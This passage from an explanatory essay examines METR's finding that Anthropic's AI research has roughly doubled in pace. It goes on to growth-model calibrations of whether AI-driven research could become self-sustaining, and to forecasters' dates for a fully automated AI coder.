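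The unreleased models weaken this objection. Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change, but he thinks this explanation fails once the internal models are included. A single jump would raise every later model above the old trend line without speeding up the gains from one model to the next.

Anthropic trained larger models before October 2025 too, and if those runs brought jumps, the old slope includes them. Anyone who removes the jump from the later period should also remove similar jumps from the earlier one, which lowers the old slope and raises the ratio again. How much the ratio rises depends on how unusual the Mythos run was, and only Anthropic knows how much larger that run was than earlier ones.

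In another reply to Ord, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris points out that the test scores are not the main reason METR reached its conclusion, just the part Anthropic didn't redact. METR says the redacted evidence made it take a doubling more seriously. That is a reason to keep the estimate above 1.4, but readers can't tell how far above, because outsiders can't examine that evidence.

More time will help settle this dispute. If the underlying rate in the example stayed at 14 points a year, the single jump of 5 points would make the average 19 after one year but 16.5 after two, and the measured ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.65. If the ratio stays near 1.9 or rises, one large training run can't be the explanation.

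### What METR attributes to AI

METR first considered whether the faster pace came from Anthropic using more compute. Companies were already increasing their training compute rapidly, and the earlier rate of progress reflects that, so compute could explain the change only if it had started growing faster than before. METR had the figures and says it is confident that this was not the cause. Ord's objection is compatible with this finding, because compute can grow at a steady rate over several years while individual training runs grow unevenly, with one run much larger than the last.

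Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might also have sped up progress. According to 80,000 Hours, METR thinks such causes may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR expected any acceleration to require remarkable growth in some input, and the use of AI had certainly grown that much.

Researchers also told METR that AI had greatly sped up work in their areas. One described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". There are early signs of Claude doing substantial research by itself in several parts of the training process, though METR was told that most of the gain still comes from AI assisting people.

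The timing also supports the claim that AI is now the main cause, but less than it seems to. The scores began to rise faster in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. However, METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025. The claim depends more on what happened in 2026, as Anthropic used AI more and more.

METR's best guess is that about 80% of today's acceleration comes from AI. That is a share of the increase in pace, not of the research itself. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 without it. AI therefore makes Anthropic 2/1.2, or about 1.67, times as fast as it would otherwise be now. The table repeats this calculation for other estimates of the acceleration, keeping the share at 80%.

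| Pace compared with the earlier period | Pace without AI | How many times faster AI makes Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 1.4 | 1.08 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

The share is also uncertain, and a smaller share would lower the factors in the last column. Still, every effect in the table matters to Amodei's argument, and none is close to the productivity gains that staff report.

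METR reached the 80% with very little measurement, mostly by ruling out other explanations and then judging how much of what remained was due to AI. That method is reliable only if METR considered all the important alternatives. For example, a large increase in reinforcement learning could keep raising scores for a year before the gains ran out. Kokotajlo suggested this explanation for the earlier acceleration. METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and may have dealt with this possibility thoroughly, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80%.

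### Staff who feel twelve times as productive

The twelvefold productivity figure that Anthropic's staff reported in October comes from informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system. METR regards these answers as very weak evidence of a company-wide speed-up because, according to Infobae, people put little effort into answering and one person's gain isn't the same as the company's.

When METR published its own survey of AI users in May, it warned that people find it hard to answer complicated questions about quantities accurately. An Anthropic employee has to imagine doing her current work without AI, and she may hardly remember how long it used to take. METR still considers surveys a useful complement to other evidence because they are cheap and can address questions that researchers couldn't otherwise study.

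Both figures could in principle be right. Suppose staff produce 12 times as much and AI makes Anthropic 1.67 times as fast. If each doubling of staff output raises the pace by the same percentage, that percentage is only 15%, which would mean that compute, or something else staff can't produce more of, limits progress very strongly. If staff are exaggerating and the true gain is threefold, each doubling raises the pace by 38%. The polls therefore can't show how much faster research has become unless we also know how strongly the other inputs limit it.

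METR says the interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but they are just as consistent with a factor of 1.3. In April, Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the exact survey question and how long people spent answering it, and to have senior staff give considered estimates of a precisely defined speed-up. Such estimates from a few people who know the data would be better evidence than hundreds of quick replies.

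### No clear bottleneck, with low confidence

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It did not see evidence that limits on new algorithmic ideas, training compute, compute for experiments, or data would prevent further progress. METR says it isn't confident in this assessment because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

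Even if METR's finding is right, shortages could slow Anthropic down without preventing progress. The company's researchers may wait for chips every day while its models go on improving. METR concludes that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration, and it can't rule out a much faster pace within six months. But METR's failure to find an obstacle doesn't show that there isn't one, and outside experts on chips or data can't point out anything it missed because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

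### The tasks behind the index

METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and make success easy to check reliably. A program or another model can grade the tasks in the AECI. As with time horizons, scores on such tasks may improve faster than the ability to do messier work, so the 1.9 could be right for the index but too high for the broader abilities that powerful AI requires.

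The error could also go the other way. METR notes that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. In mathematics, for example, models began solving famous problems without any great acceleration in their scores.

Revenue offers a rough public check, because customers pay for useful work rather than benchmark scores. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. These figures don't show whether Anthropic's own models became useful at a faster rate, since revenue also depends on prices, sales staff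 and the supply of chips.

### What the redactions cost

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR was also free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

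Readers therefore know what METR believes but not much about why. METR says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it, so a second team might have read the same 100 pages and settled on 1.4. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check. But he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. He calls this a trade-off that Anthropic is still assessing. He also says METR had complete independence to form its own conclusions.

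The roadmap argument is a good reason to keep research methods secret. If a particular way of using Claude had sped up training, competitors would copy it within weeks. The argument is much less convincing for withholding evidence that would reveal little to competitors, such as a growth rate without the method behind it. Since outsiders don't know what Anthropic removed, they can't tell how much of it described research methods. Anthropic's commercial interest and its safety argument also favour the same cuts, so the safety argument can't show which of the two led Anthropic to make them.

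Anthropic's public and private risk reports show why access matters. In its August public report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

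Calling 1.97 "less than two" is accurate, but "about two" would have been much more informative. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

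Ajeya Cotra read her METR colleagues' findings as showing that Anthropic had passed the threshold by the autumn, and Anthropic has since said in a filing for its share sale that it has passed it, according to 80,000 Hours. Anthropic's agreement makes it less likely that METR badly misread the data, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both judgements are based on much of the same internal evidence.

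### How outsiders could check the result

The most useful check, which requires no further access, is for Epoch to score models as capable as Models 2 to 4 when Anthropic releases them. If the public record keeps rising by 14 points a year, it will gain about 7 points in six months. At 1.4 times that rate it will gain about 10, and at 1.9 times about 13. Points on the AECI and Epoch's index aren't comparable because the scales differ, but a real change of pace in general ability should show up as a similar ratio on both. A longer delay before release could still hide that change for some time.

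Anthropic could make the check possible sooner by having Epoch test the unreleased models on its public benchmarks and publish only the combined scores. It would also help to publish when each model finished training and when it was released. Suppose the model that scored 120 in the invented example finished training in July 2025 and was released that October, while the one that scored 139 finished training in October 2026 and remains unreleased. Counting from the first model's release to the end of the second's training gives 12 months and a rate of 19 points a year, but the two models finished training 15 months apart, so the true rate is 15.2. METR may well have handled this correctly, but outsiders need both dates to repeat the calculation.

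Checking the 80% is harder, because test scores can't show what Anthropic would have achieved without AI. The company could get better evidence by giving a new internal model to some randomly chosen research teams a month before the others, then comparing how much each team improved the next model. Teams share ideas and compute, which would make the comparison less reliable, and a month may be too short for the research to produce results. Still, this would test the cause directly rather than by ruling out other explanations.

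Another group needs to review the evidence that is too sensitive to publish. It could study the full 100 pages under the same secrecy agreement and publish only its own estimates of the acceleration and of AI's share. Mowshowitz favours the journalist Kelsey Piper's more forceful suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena wouldn't require the company's consent and could also cover the data that Anthropic refused to give METR.

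## Testing whether faster research feeds on itself

If METR is right, Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before, and most of the increase comes from AI. The loop will bring powerful AI much closer only if the pace keeps rising, and one doubling doesn't guarantee that it will. Many technologies help to improve themselves without their progress continually speeding up. *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee, uses the term "weak recursion" for the ordinary case, in which a technology is a key input into its own production. Whether AI research stays in that ordinary case depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much AI can achieve without more chips.

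### A growth equation for software

The economist Charles Jones published a model of research in 1995 that most people in this debate now use. Applied to AI, it reads

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · R^λ

A is the level of AI software. If A doubles, a company can train an equally good model with half the compute. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 in seven years. R is research input, the combined effort of people, AI and experiments. The constant c only sets the units.

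The exponent λ describes how the speed of progress changes when more research goes on at the same time. Doubling R multiplies that speed by 2^λ. Economists usually assume that λ is below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

The exponent β describes how much harder progress gets as the software improves. Dividing the equation by A gives A's growth rate, c · R^λ / A^β. With R fixed, each doubling of A divides that rate by 2^β. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady growth has needed more and more research, so β is well above zero there.

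Suppose λ and β are both 1, and AI doubles a company's research input once. The growth rate doubles immediately. But once A has also doubled, the problems are twice as hard and the growth rate is back where it started, though the company keeps the better software it found in the meantime.

The pace can keep rising only if research input keeps rising. If research input R grows in proportion to the software level A, because better software makes better AI researchers, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). When λ is larger than β, this growth rate rises with A, and progress speeds up without more people or chips. When λ is smaller, progress slows even though AI is doing more research every month.

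Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take about 9.7 and 7.9 months with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, or about 14.8 and 18.2 months with the two values swapped.

In the accelerating case, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 64 months. Real software can't become infinitely good, so the equation must stop being true before then. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that such growth is harder to reach than the economic models suggest, partly because those models leave out the time each cycle of improvement takes. If a company needs at least three months to train and test each new model, doubling times can't keep shrinking towards zero unless each new model is a bigger advance than the last. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but A would be finite on every date.

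### Estimating λ/β

Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β without knowing either exponent. If software efficiency A has been growing at a steady rate, the rise in R^λ must have just offset the rise in A^β. The ratio is then the logarithmic growth rate of A divided by that of the research input R. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) calls this ratio the "returns to R&D". If it is 1, doubling the research input eventually doubles software efficiency, and if it is 2, efficiency quadruples.

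Cunningham and colleagues estimate that A and R have each roughly tripled every year, which gives ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. This is exactly the borderline, so even small errors in the estimates could change the answer, and the actual errors are not small. The table keeps the tripling of R and uses the other estimates of software progress they collected.

| Yearly growth of A | What the estimate covers | λ/β |
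|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pre-training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Pre-training at the largest scale | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Pre-training, the value they use | 1.0 |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 2.1 |

Researchers make these estimates of A by working out how much of the improvement in models would come from extra training compute and attributing the rest to software. Companies have published little about the compute used to train models released since 2024, so the share attributed to software is now especially uncertain.

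The growth of R is also a guess. Staff numbers at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. But nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI agents. If A tripled each year while R only doubled, the ratio would be 1.6. If agents have made R grow much faster than threefold, the ratio would be below 1.

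Jones built his model for economies in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. AI companies might multiply their research labour a hundredfold in a few years. A ratio fitted to slow growth may not hold for such a jump, especially if the new researchers are all copies of one AI model and tend to produce the same ideas.

### Adding scarce compute

The equation treats research input as a single quantity, but research needs both labour and experiments. A standard way to combine them is

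R = [½ L^ρ + ½ E^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here L is research labour, whether human or AI, and E is compute for experiments. Both equal 1 today. The elasticity of substitution, σ, which Kwa applied to code and other work, here measures how well labour can replace compute. If σ is high, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by thinking harder about which experiments to run, but if it is low, they mostly wait for chips.

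With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes R = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/E). Ten times the labour with the same chips gives 1 / (0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82 times the research input. Even unlimited labour gives 1 / 0.5, or twice the input. With σ = 2, ρ is 0.5, and ten times the labour gives (0.5 × √10 + 0.5)², or 4.3 times the input, which keeps rising without limit as labour grows.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
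|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

Any σ below 1 limits what labour can achieve with fixed compute, but the limit can be too high to matter soon. If σ is 0.5, a company would be close to the limit after one large increase in labour. If σ is 0.8, it could multiply its labour a hundredfold and still reach only a third of the limit.

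Scarce compute also makes the loop's threshold harder to meet. If AI labour grows in proportion to A while compute stays fixed, progress accelerates only when λ/β multiplied by labour's share is above 1. Labour's share is the percentage by which R rises when labour rises by 1%. It starts at 0.5, so λ/β must be above 2. After a tenfold rise in labour, the share is 0.09 if σ is 0.5 and 0.76 if σ is 2, so λ/β must be above 11 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. Every estimate in the earlier table is far below 11, but the highest is well above 1.3.

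In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies responded to changes in the relative price of labour and compute. If companies shift strongly towards whichever gets cheaper, the two must be good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the formula above. The later paper by Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, describes the findings as inconclusive.

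Much of the difficulty is that nobody knows how big an experiment has to be. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that software progress could keep accelerating on fixed hardware because better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If A doubles and each experiment then needs half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many. Labour and the number of experiments both grow in proportion to A, so R does too, whatever σ is, and the original condition (λ greater than β) applies again.

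That works for experiments of a fixed difficulty, such as training a model as good as last year's. If researchers can only learn what they need from models close to the current best, the experiments grow with the models. Training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, faster than the stock of chips, so a company whose own stock grew only as fast as the world's could run fewer such experiments each year. Researchers clearly run both kinds, since some ideas that work on small models fail at full size.

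Companies could learn more about σ without spending much. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Giving randomly chosen teams more researchers or more compute would be more reliable but expensive.

For now, forecasters use rough rules. In spring 2026, Todd assumed that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because progress also needs compute. He also reports that Anthropic expected a fourfold gain in its researchers' productivity to less than double the pace of progress.

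### A first calibration of the loop

The most careful attempt to measure the whole loop is the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists led by a researcher at METR. They ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI capabilities improve at an increasing rate even when staff, chips and other outside inputs stop growing. They use this term instead of the disputed "recursive self-improvement".

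They don't assume that research input grows in proportion to A. They multiply three numbers, and the loop sustains itself if the product is above 1:

(return to research) × (rise in research input per unit of AI capability) × (rise in capability per unit of software progress)

They put the return to research, λ/β, at about 1. For the last number, they look at how scores on Epoch's capabilities index rise with training compute. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), or 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that improving software by some factor raises the score as much as increasing compute by the same factor.

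Nobody has measured the middle number, so they calculate how large it would have to be. Since 1 × 0.154 × 6.5 equals 1, each additional point on the index must raise research input by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

They then compare this with the recent past. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Claude Code. Studies from that time had found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain, which is 9% per point over the 16 points. A doubling of A would then have raised research input by a factor of only 1.5, short of the required factor of 2.

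The 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their productivity gain, and any such gain raises total research input by a smaller percentage, because research also uses compute. They conclude that the feedback loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

They also think the effect is getting stronger. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may well have helped research more than the first ones did. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

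A second method in the paper uses spending instead of opinions. By older estimates, a model that scores one point higher can do the work of about 16% to 35% more copies of the old one. How much that helps research depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI. Under the formula, the loop would sustain itself at the 35% estimate only if that share were at least about half. At 16%, even spending the entire budget on running AI would not quite be enough.

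Companies don't publish that share, but OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, so it could now be anything from a trivial amount to most of OpenAI's research compute. Publishing the actual figure would be very informative.

In a METR note with the same title as the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) describe the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper's September version came out before METR's assessment of Anthropic. As of 22 November, METR had listed no later note with a new calibration.

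Anthropic's staff claimed an average gain of four times in March and twelve times in October. Over those seven months, the best public score on Epoch's index would rise by about 8 points at its recent pace, or by nearly 16 if Anthropic was moving 1.9 times as fast. The threefold increase in the claimed gain is therefore roughly 7% to 14% per point, and the top of that range is just under the threshold. METR considers these self-reports very weak evidence, so the real figure is probably well below 14%. However, if the staff exaggerated by a similar factor both times, the rate of increase could still be about right.

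Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's findings that each recent point on the index must have added more to software research than earlier points did. That also suggests the loop has strengthened since the period Cunningham and colleagues measured.

### Naam's estimate and Davidson's toy model

Ramez Naam is more pessimistic in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimating that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve itself without human help at some point, but with diminishing returns, and doubts that progress will become explosive without a major conceptual breakthrough. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

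The formula from Cunningham and colleagues shows what one must believe to agree with him. The table uses the other two numbers from their calibration and varies only the gain in research input over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

| Gain in research input over 16 points | How many times stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 9 |
| 1.6 times | 5 |
| 2.5 times | 2.7 |
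| 4 times | 1.8 |
| 12 times | 1 |

Naam's range corresponds to a gain of about 1.3 to 1.6, which is realistic for the first half of 2026. Redwood Research estimated a gain of about 1.55 for Anthropic's staff, which would raise total research input by less than that. So his estimate and the paper's 9% differ mostly because the 9% relies on the staff's unadjusted claim of a fourfold gain. A loop that has to become five times stronger could still reach the threshold soon, since most of the gain from AI appeared within about a year.

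Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought report with Eth, has a toy model that predicts superintelligence in around a year, according to Lifland and colleagues, if a "software-only singularity" happens. This is a loop that sustains itself through better software without waiting for more chips. The prediction is compatible with Naam's view, because Naam argues that the condition isn't met.

Even if this condition is met, growth can run away within a year only if the feedback loop is strong. The growth equation, which isn't Davidson's model, gives a sense of how strong. If A used to triple every year, it doubled every 7.6 months, and doubling the pace shortens that to 3.8 months. For growth to run away within 12 months, each doubling would then have to take about 68% as long as the previous one, which requires λ to exceed β by 0.55. If each doubling takes 90% as long, growth takes 38 months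 to run away. A loop just above the threshold would therefore make a difference over several years but not much within one.

### Ways an acceleration could fade

The loop could also be strong enough for a while and then weaken. AI agents have contributed to leading research mainly by finding improvements that were easy to reach. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare this to a robot that helps pick apples. Once it has stripped the branches it can reach, the harvest depends on people again until someone builds a taller robot. A new model could therefore bring a burst of discoveries soon after its release, and anyone who measured the pace then would overestimate how long it could last.

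AI may also help with only some parts of training. By Amdahl's law, if two processes each use half the compute and AI improves only one, even perfecting it only doubles overall efficiency. The feedback loop then stalls unless AI starts to improve the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and think they are likely. They expect the biggest gains where results are easy to check, such as making models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures.

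Another possibility is that new methods need larger computers to be of any use. Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that software progress has been much faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. With T = 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more compute. If this were close to the truth, a laboratory full of brilliant AI researchers would soon have methods that it couldn't use.

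But another explanation for the finding is that companies expected to have more compute every year, so their researchers looked for methods that work well on large models. If chips became the main constraint, AI researchers could look for methods that get more out of small models. The historical data can't show how much they would find, because nobody at the leading companies has had a strong reason to look for such methods.

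An acceleration could also last but remain narrow. The loop needs only the abilities that improve AI software, and AI could keep getting better at these without becoming much better at running a hospital or managing a film crew. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration could still lead to a broad one if, for example, the AI discovered a method that lets models learn new work from a few examples.

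### Chips, power and money

Amodei assumes that the ordinary trend continues underneath any gain from the loop, and that trend depends heavily on chips. At the calibration's 6.5 points for each factor of e, a yearly tripling of A adds about 7 points to a model's score, and a four- to fivefold rise in training compute adds another 9 to 10. The total of 16 to 18 points is close to the 14 to 16 points a year by which the best public score has been rising. By this estimate, compute accounts for more than half of the progress. If training compute stopped growing, software would have to improve about 2.4 times as fast to keep the present pace.

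*Iron Makes Iron* mentions sceptics who observed that Anthropic's progress seems to come from spending on compute, which is growing even faster. METR ruled out compute as the reason the pace increased, but the sceptics' point still matters for the future, because AI's contribution would have to make up for any slowdown in chips before it could speed up progress.

A datacentre needs processors, memory chips, power and a site, and a shortage of any one of them limits how much compute a company can add. Local opposition is already making sites harder to get. Developers cancelled at least 20 American datacentre projects because of it in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. They had cancelled projects worth $85 billion over three years.

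Money is also a limit, though a more distant one. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing 3.3-fold a year, while the price of compute has historically fallen by about 30% a year, so keeping up that growth means spending 2.3 times as much each year. An industry that starts at, say, $500 billion a year would be spending about $14 trillion a year after four years, nearly half of annual US output. Spending can't keep growing at that rate for long unless AI makes the economy grow very fast, but investors could plausibly pay for one or two years of it.

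Prices may not keep falling, either. Todd noted in the spring that the price of renting compute had risen by 30% in four months. He estimates that a chip renting for $2 an hour can run about ten GPT-5-level AI workers. If AI could do the full job of a remote office worker, the chip's rental price could approach the $50 an hour that such workers earn. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses Dwarkesh Patel's similar argument that compute might become more than ten times as expensive in the coming years. An AI company would then have to pay far more for each experiment or give up a lot of revenue to keep its own chips for research.

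The same high prices would give everyone a reason to make more chips. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes how this could become a separate feedback loop. A chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of a skilled person could earn $20 or even $200 an hour. The revenue would pay for more chips, which would run more AI workers and train better models, and some of those workers could help speed up chip production. This loop doesn't require λ to exceed β, so it could drive an acceleration even if software research ran into steeply diminishing returns.

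The economic loop depends on how much AI earns and on how fast factories and power plants can expand. So far, leading AI companies have paid for much of their computing with investors' money instead of revenue, so the loop could be interrupted if investors pulled back before AI earned enough to support it. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but had low confidence in that judgment. Cunningham and colleagues left the economic loops out of their calibration partly because they expect these loops to work more slowly than the software loop. Within Amodei's one to two years, companies will mostly have to use chips and power already ordered, so any further acceleration would have to come largely from software.

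## Turning a measured speed-up into a date

METR's estimate describes the present pace at one company. To get a date from it, a forecaster also has to judge how much further AI must improve and whether the pace will keep rising. The AI Futures Project has published a detailed attempt to do this, with new forecasts in April, August and November 2026. METR's assessment made the November dates much earlier.

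The group's AI Futures Model simulates progress in three stages. AI first takes over coding, then research taste, and finally improves itself with little human help. Throughout, the model tracks effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. A company that doubles its training compute and halves the compute its methods need has four times the effective compute. Nobody can observe how much effective compute an automated coder requires, so the group estimates it by extrapolating from something measurable today, and during 2026 the group changed which measure it uses.

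### Where the model puts the automated coder

Until the summer, a forecaster using the model chose the 80% time horizon that an automated coder would need and a doubling time for that horizon. In April, the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had cut the required horizon from three years of work to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He had also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. His median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland, who now assumed a doubling time of 4.5 months, moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030.

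By a rough calculation, the change in doubling time affected the date more than the change in the amount of work required. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of four hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or nine doublings more. Those doublings take 49 months at 5.5 months each and 36 months at four, a difference of 13 months. Requiring three years of work instead of one adds 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster rate.

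Even the faster rate puts a one-year horizon in early 2029, later than Kokotajlo's median. The group expects the doublings to speed up. One argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so the trend must reach infinity on some finite date. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that nobody works on one task for longer than a career. An engineer who spends a quarter of 40 working years on software does only ten years of it, so a ten-year horizon would already be superhuman, and doublings at a constant rate would also reach it.

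Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that they didn't know how long a horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough. So in August they added two other measures, revenue and coding uplift.

The leading developer's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's capabilities index, the ECI. To get a date from this trend, the forecaster guesses how much annual revenue a company would have when it first had an automated coder. In an invented example, a company has revenue of $50 billion a year and would reach that stage at $1 trillion. It needs another 19.5 points, which takes 16 months at 15 points a year. The group expects revenue growth to slow to five- to sevenfold a year, which would make the wait 18 to 22 months. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much of its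 computing a company sells to customers.

The group prefers coding uplift, which covers only a company's software engineers. The forecaster estimates today's uplift and how quickly it is growing. The full model uses these estimates to calculate the level of ability at which AI alone could do all the coding. This calculation assumes that the share of coding tasks AI has automated rises along an S-shaped curve.

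Each forecaster weighted the three methods and then adjusted the result for what the model leaves out. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered faults and for shortages of data. Brendan Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

| August forecast for an automated coder | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
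|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasts share a model and most of their evidence, yet their medians span more than two years. All the dates are based on the assumption that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a pause or a new law that slowed development would make the dates later.

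### An extrapolation by hand

The simplest version of the uplift method needs only three numbers. It assumes that the gain from AI, which is the uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. If today's uplift is u, the gain doubles every d months, and the finish line is an uplift of U, the wait in months is

d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months for the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. To reach an uplift of 10, the gain has to grow from 1 to 9. That takes 3.17 doublings, or about 16 months, which gives a date of December 2027. If the gain doubles only every ten months, it takes about 32 months, until April 2029. Kokotajlo thinks an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, which would take 21 months at his doubling time, until May 2028. His overall median is six months earlier, partly because the full model lets the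 doublings speed up.

This table gives the months until an uplift of 10 for other starting values.

| Uplift today | Gain doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 17 | 25 | 49 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 21 | 42 |
| 2 | 11 | 16 | 32 |
| 4 | 6 | 8 | 16 |

The date depends most on the doubling time. Doubling it doubles the wait, regardless of the other numbers. Halving today's gain or doubling the required gain adds only one doubling time. Today's uplift would have to be 1.11 instead of 2 to add 16 months by itself.

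The doubling time is also hard to estimate. In surveys, Anthropic's staff put their coding uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. The gain above 1 rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. But the later figure reflects Mythos Preview, a model well above the company's earlier trend. Lifland and colleagues corrected for this by treating the model as if it had come out when the earlier trend would have reached its level, which gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months because researchers he respects thought growth was slower. With his other estimates unchanged, an automated coder would arrive in about 8 months if the doubling time were two months and in 15 if it were 3.5, compared with 21 under his own estimate.

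His starting value of 2 is also a compromise. METR's trial suggested an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considers too low, while the staff survey suggested 4. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7 for all kinds of AI research labour.

Some of this disagreement is about definitions. The researcher in the earlier example could truthfully report an uplift of 1.56 for her old tasks, 2.5 for the value of her work or 4.6 for her new tasks. METR (2026) explains in a note on uplift that these three measures always come in this order, from smallest to largest. Economists have the same problem when they measure inflation, because people buy more of whatever gets cheaper. With the gain (the uplift minus 1) doubling every five months, the same work would reach an uplift of 10 in about 20, 13 or 7 months, depending on the measure.

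### From automated coding to research taste

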